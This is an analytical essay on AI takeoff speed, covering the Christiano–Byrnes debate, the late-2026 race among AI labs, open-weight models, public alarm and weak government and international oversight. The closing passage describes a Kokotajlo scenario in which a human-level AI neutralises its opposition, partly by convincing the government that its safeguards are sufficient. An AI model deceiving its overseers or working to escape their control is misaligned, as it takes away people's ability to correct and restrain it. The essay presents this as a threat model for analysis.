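Byrnes had a better reply about the bottom of the range. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and people had used poor machine translation since the 1990s, so hardly anyone should have doubted that AI revenue would pass $1 billion. If the range starts at $10 billion instead of $10 million, late-2026 revenue covers only 34% of it and multiplies the odds by 1.5. Someone who had always expected revenue to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion should not have changed their mind yet. The test's arithmetic is sound, but its result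 depends heavily on a guess that Christiano had to make on his opponents' behalf.

Byrnes also asked why anyone cares about slow takeoff, and could think of two reasons. Earlier failures might resemble the later, catastrophic ones, and the world might change so much that present plans no longer fit. He thought AI could become as important as the internet without either being true. Christiano also thought much of the preparation could come before the economy was completely transformed. He said the world would probably be significantly changed and prepared by the time AI earned $10 trillion a year, although a full slow takeoff would mean about $100 trillion.

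In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant used Christiano's standard to argue against the gradualists. World output had not doubled in four years, and AI had no discernible effect on it. Either takeoff had not begun, and nobody yet knew whether it would be slow, or it had begun in a largely unchanged world, which Christiano would call fast. Another participant replied that takeoff had started in an unexpected form, with systems better than most people at some things and much worse at others. The first participant's argument was still correct in late 2026 if measured by output, but it is weaker if measured by rivalry and alarm, which had changed far more.

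### How close the rivals are

The leading American AI companies were very close in capability in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index when it came out on 9 November, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equalled about four months of progress. On 17 November Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Google's Neon model was also gaining customers, Forlini reports, and Amazon had just released its first open model, Ergo.

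Chinese developers were some months behind, but they made the best open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. On 3 December the leading one was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, but it still scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Strong AI was therefore spreading to many countries and companies even though most economies had barely changed.

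But the same lag will mean a larger gap in capability if AI research speeds up. Published scores also compare only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much stronger ones in-house, and outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese laboratories do too.

Rivalry among companies also differs from rivalry among states. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon compete with one another, but all four are subject to American law, so the Chinese government may see them as one actor.

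### Attention and the power to act

Alarm about AI spread in 2026 for reasons other than economic growth. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction.

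Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

Governments also responded. American states passed disclosure laws for the largest developers, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). The lawsuit might make developers more careful, but it came about four months after the attack and would not have undone lasting damage if a faster system had caused it.

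International efforts were further from being able to stop a developer. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Even if they met that deadline, they would have only a framework by late 2027, and some forecasts of takeoff span no more than a year.

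Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement does not bind the two governments that matter most to an AI race.

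To restrain a developer, a government first has to know what the developer has. Outside evaluators have some access, but in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The government then needs legal authority to intervene, and most of the new American state laws only require developers to report what they are doing. It also needs some assurance that stopping one company will not give another country the lead.

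The American government does have strong powers where it has already decided to use them. It restricts the chips that Chinese developers can rent, and its security agencies responded within days to the newly discovered weaknesses in encryption. Both cases fall under national security, where officials already had authority, staff and a clear opponent. A domestic company ahead of its foreign rivals is a harder case, because the same officials may see it as an asset.

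An alarmed government could even create the sudden lead that the continuity argument rules out. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over all the major computing centres in the country. Together they build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is far too expensive to transform the economy quickly. But the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, partly by convincing the government that its safeguards are sufficient. The government is attentive and able to act, but it uses that ability to concentrate AI in a single project.
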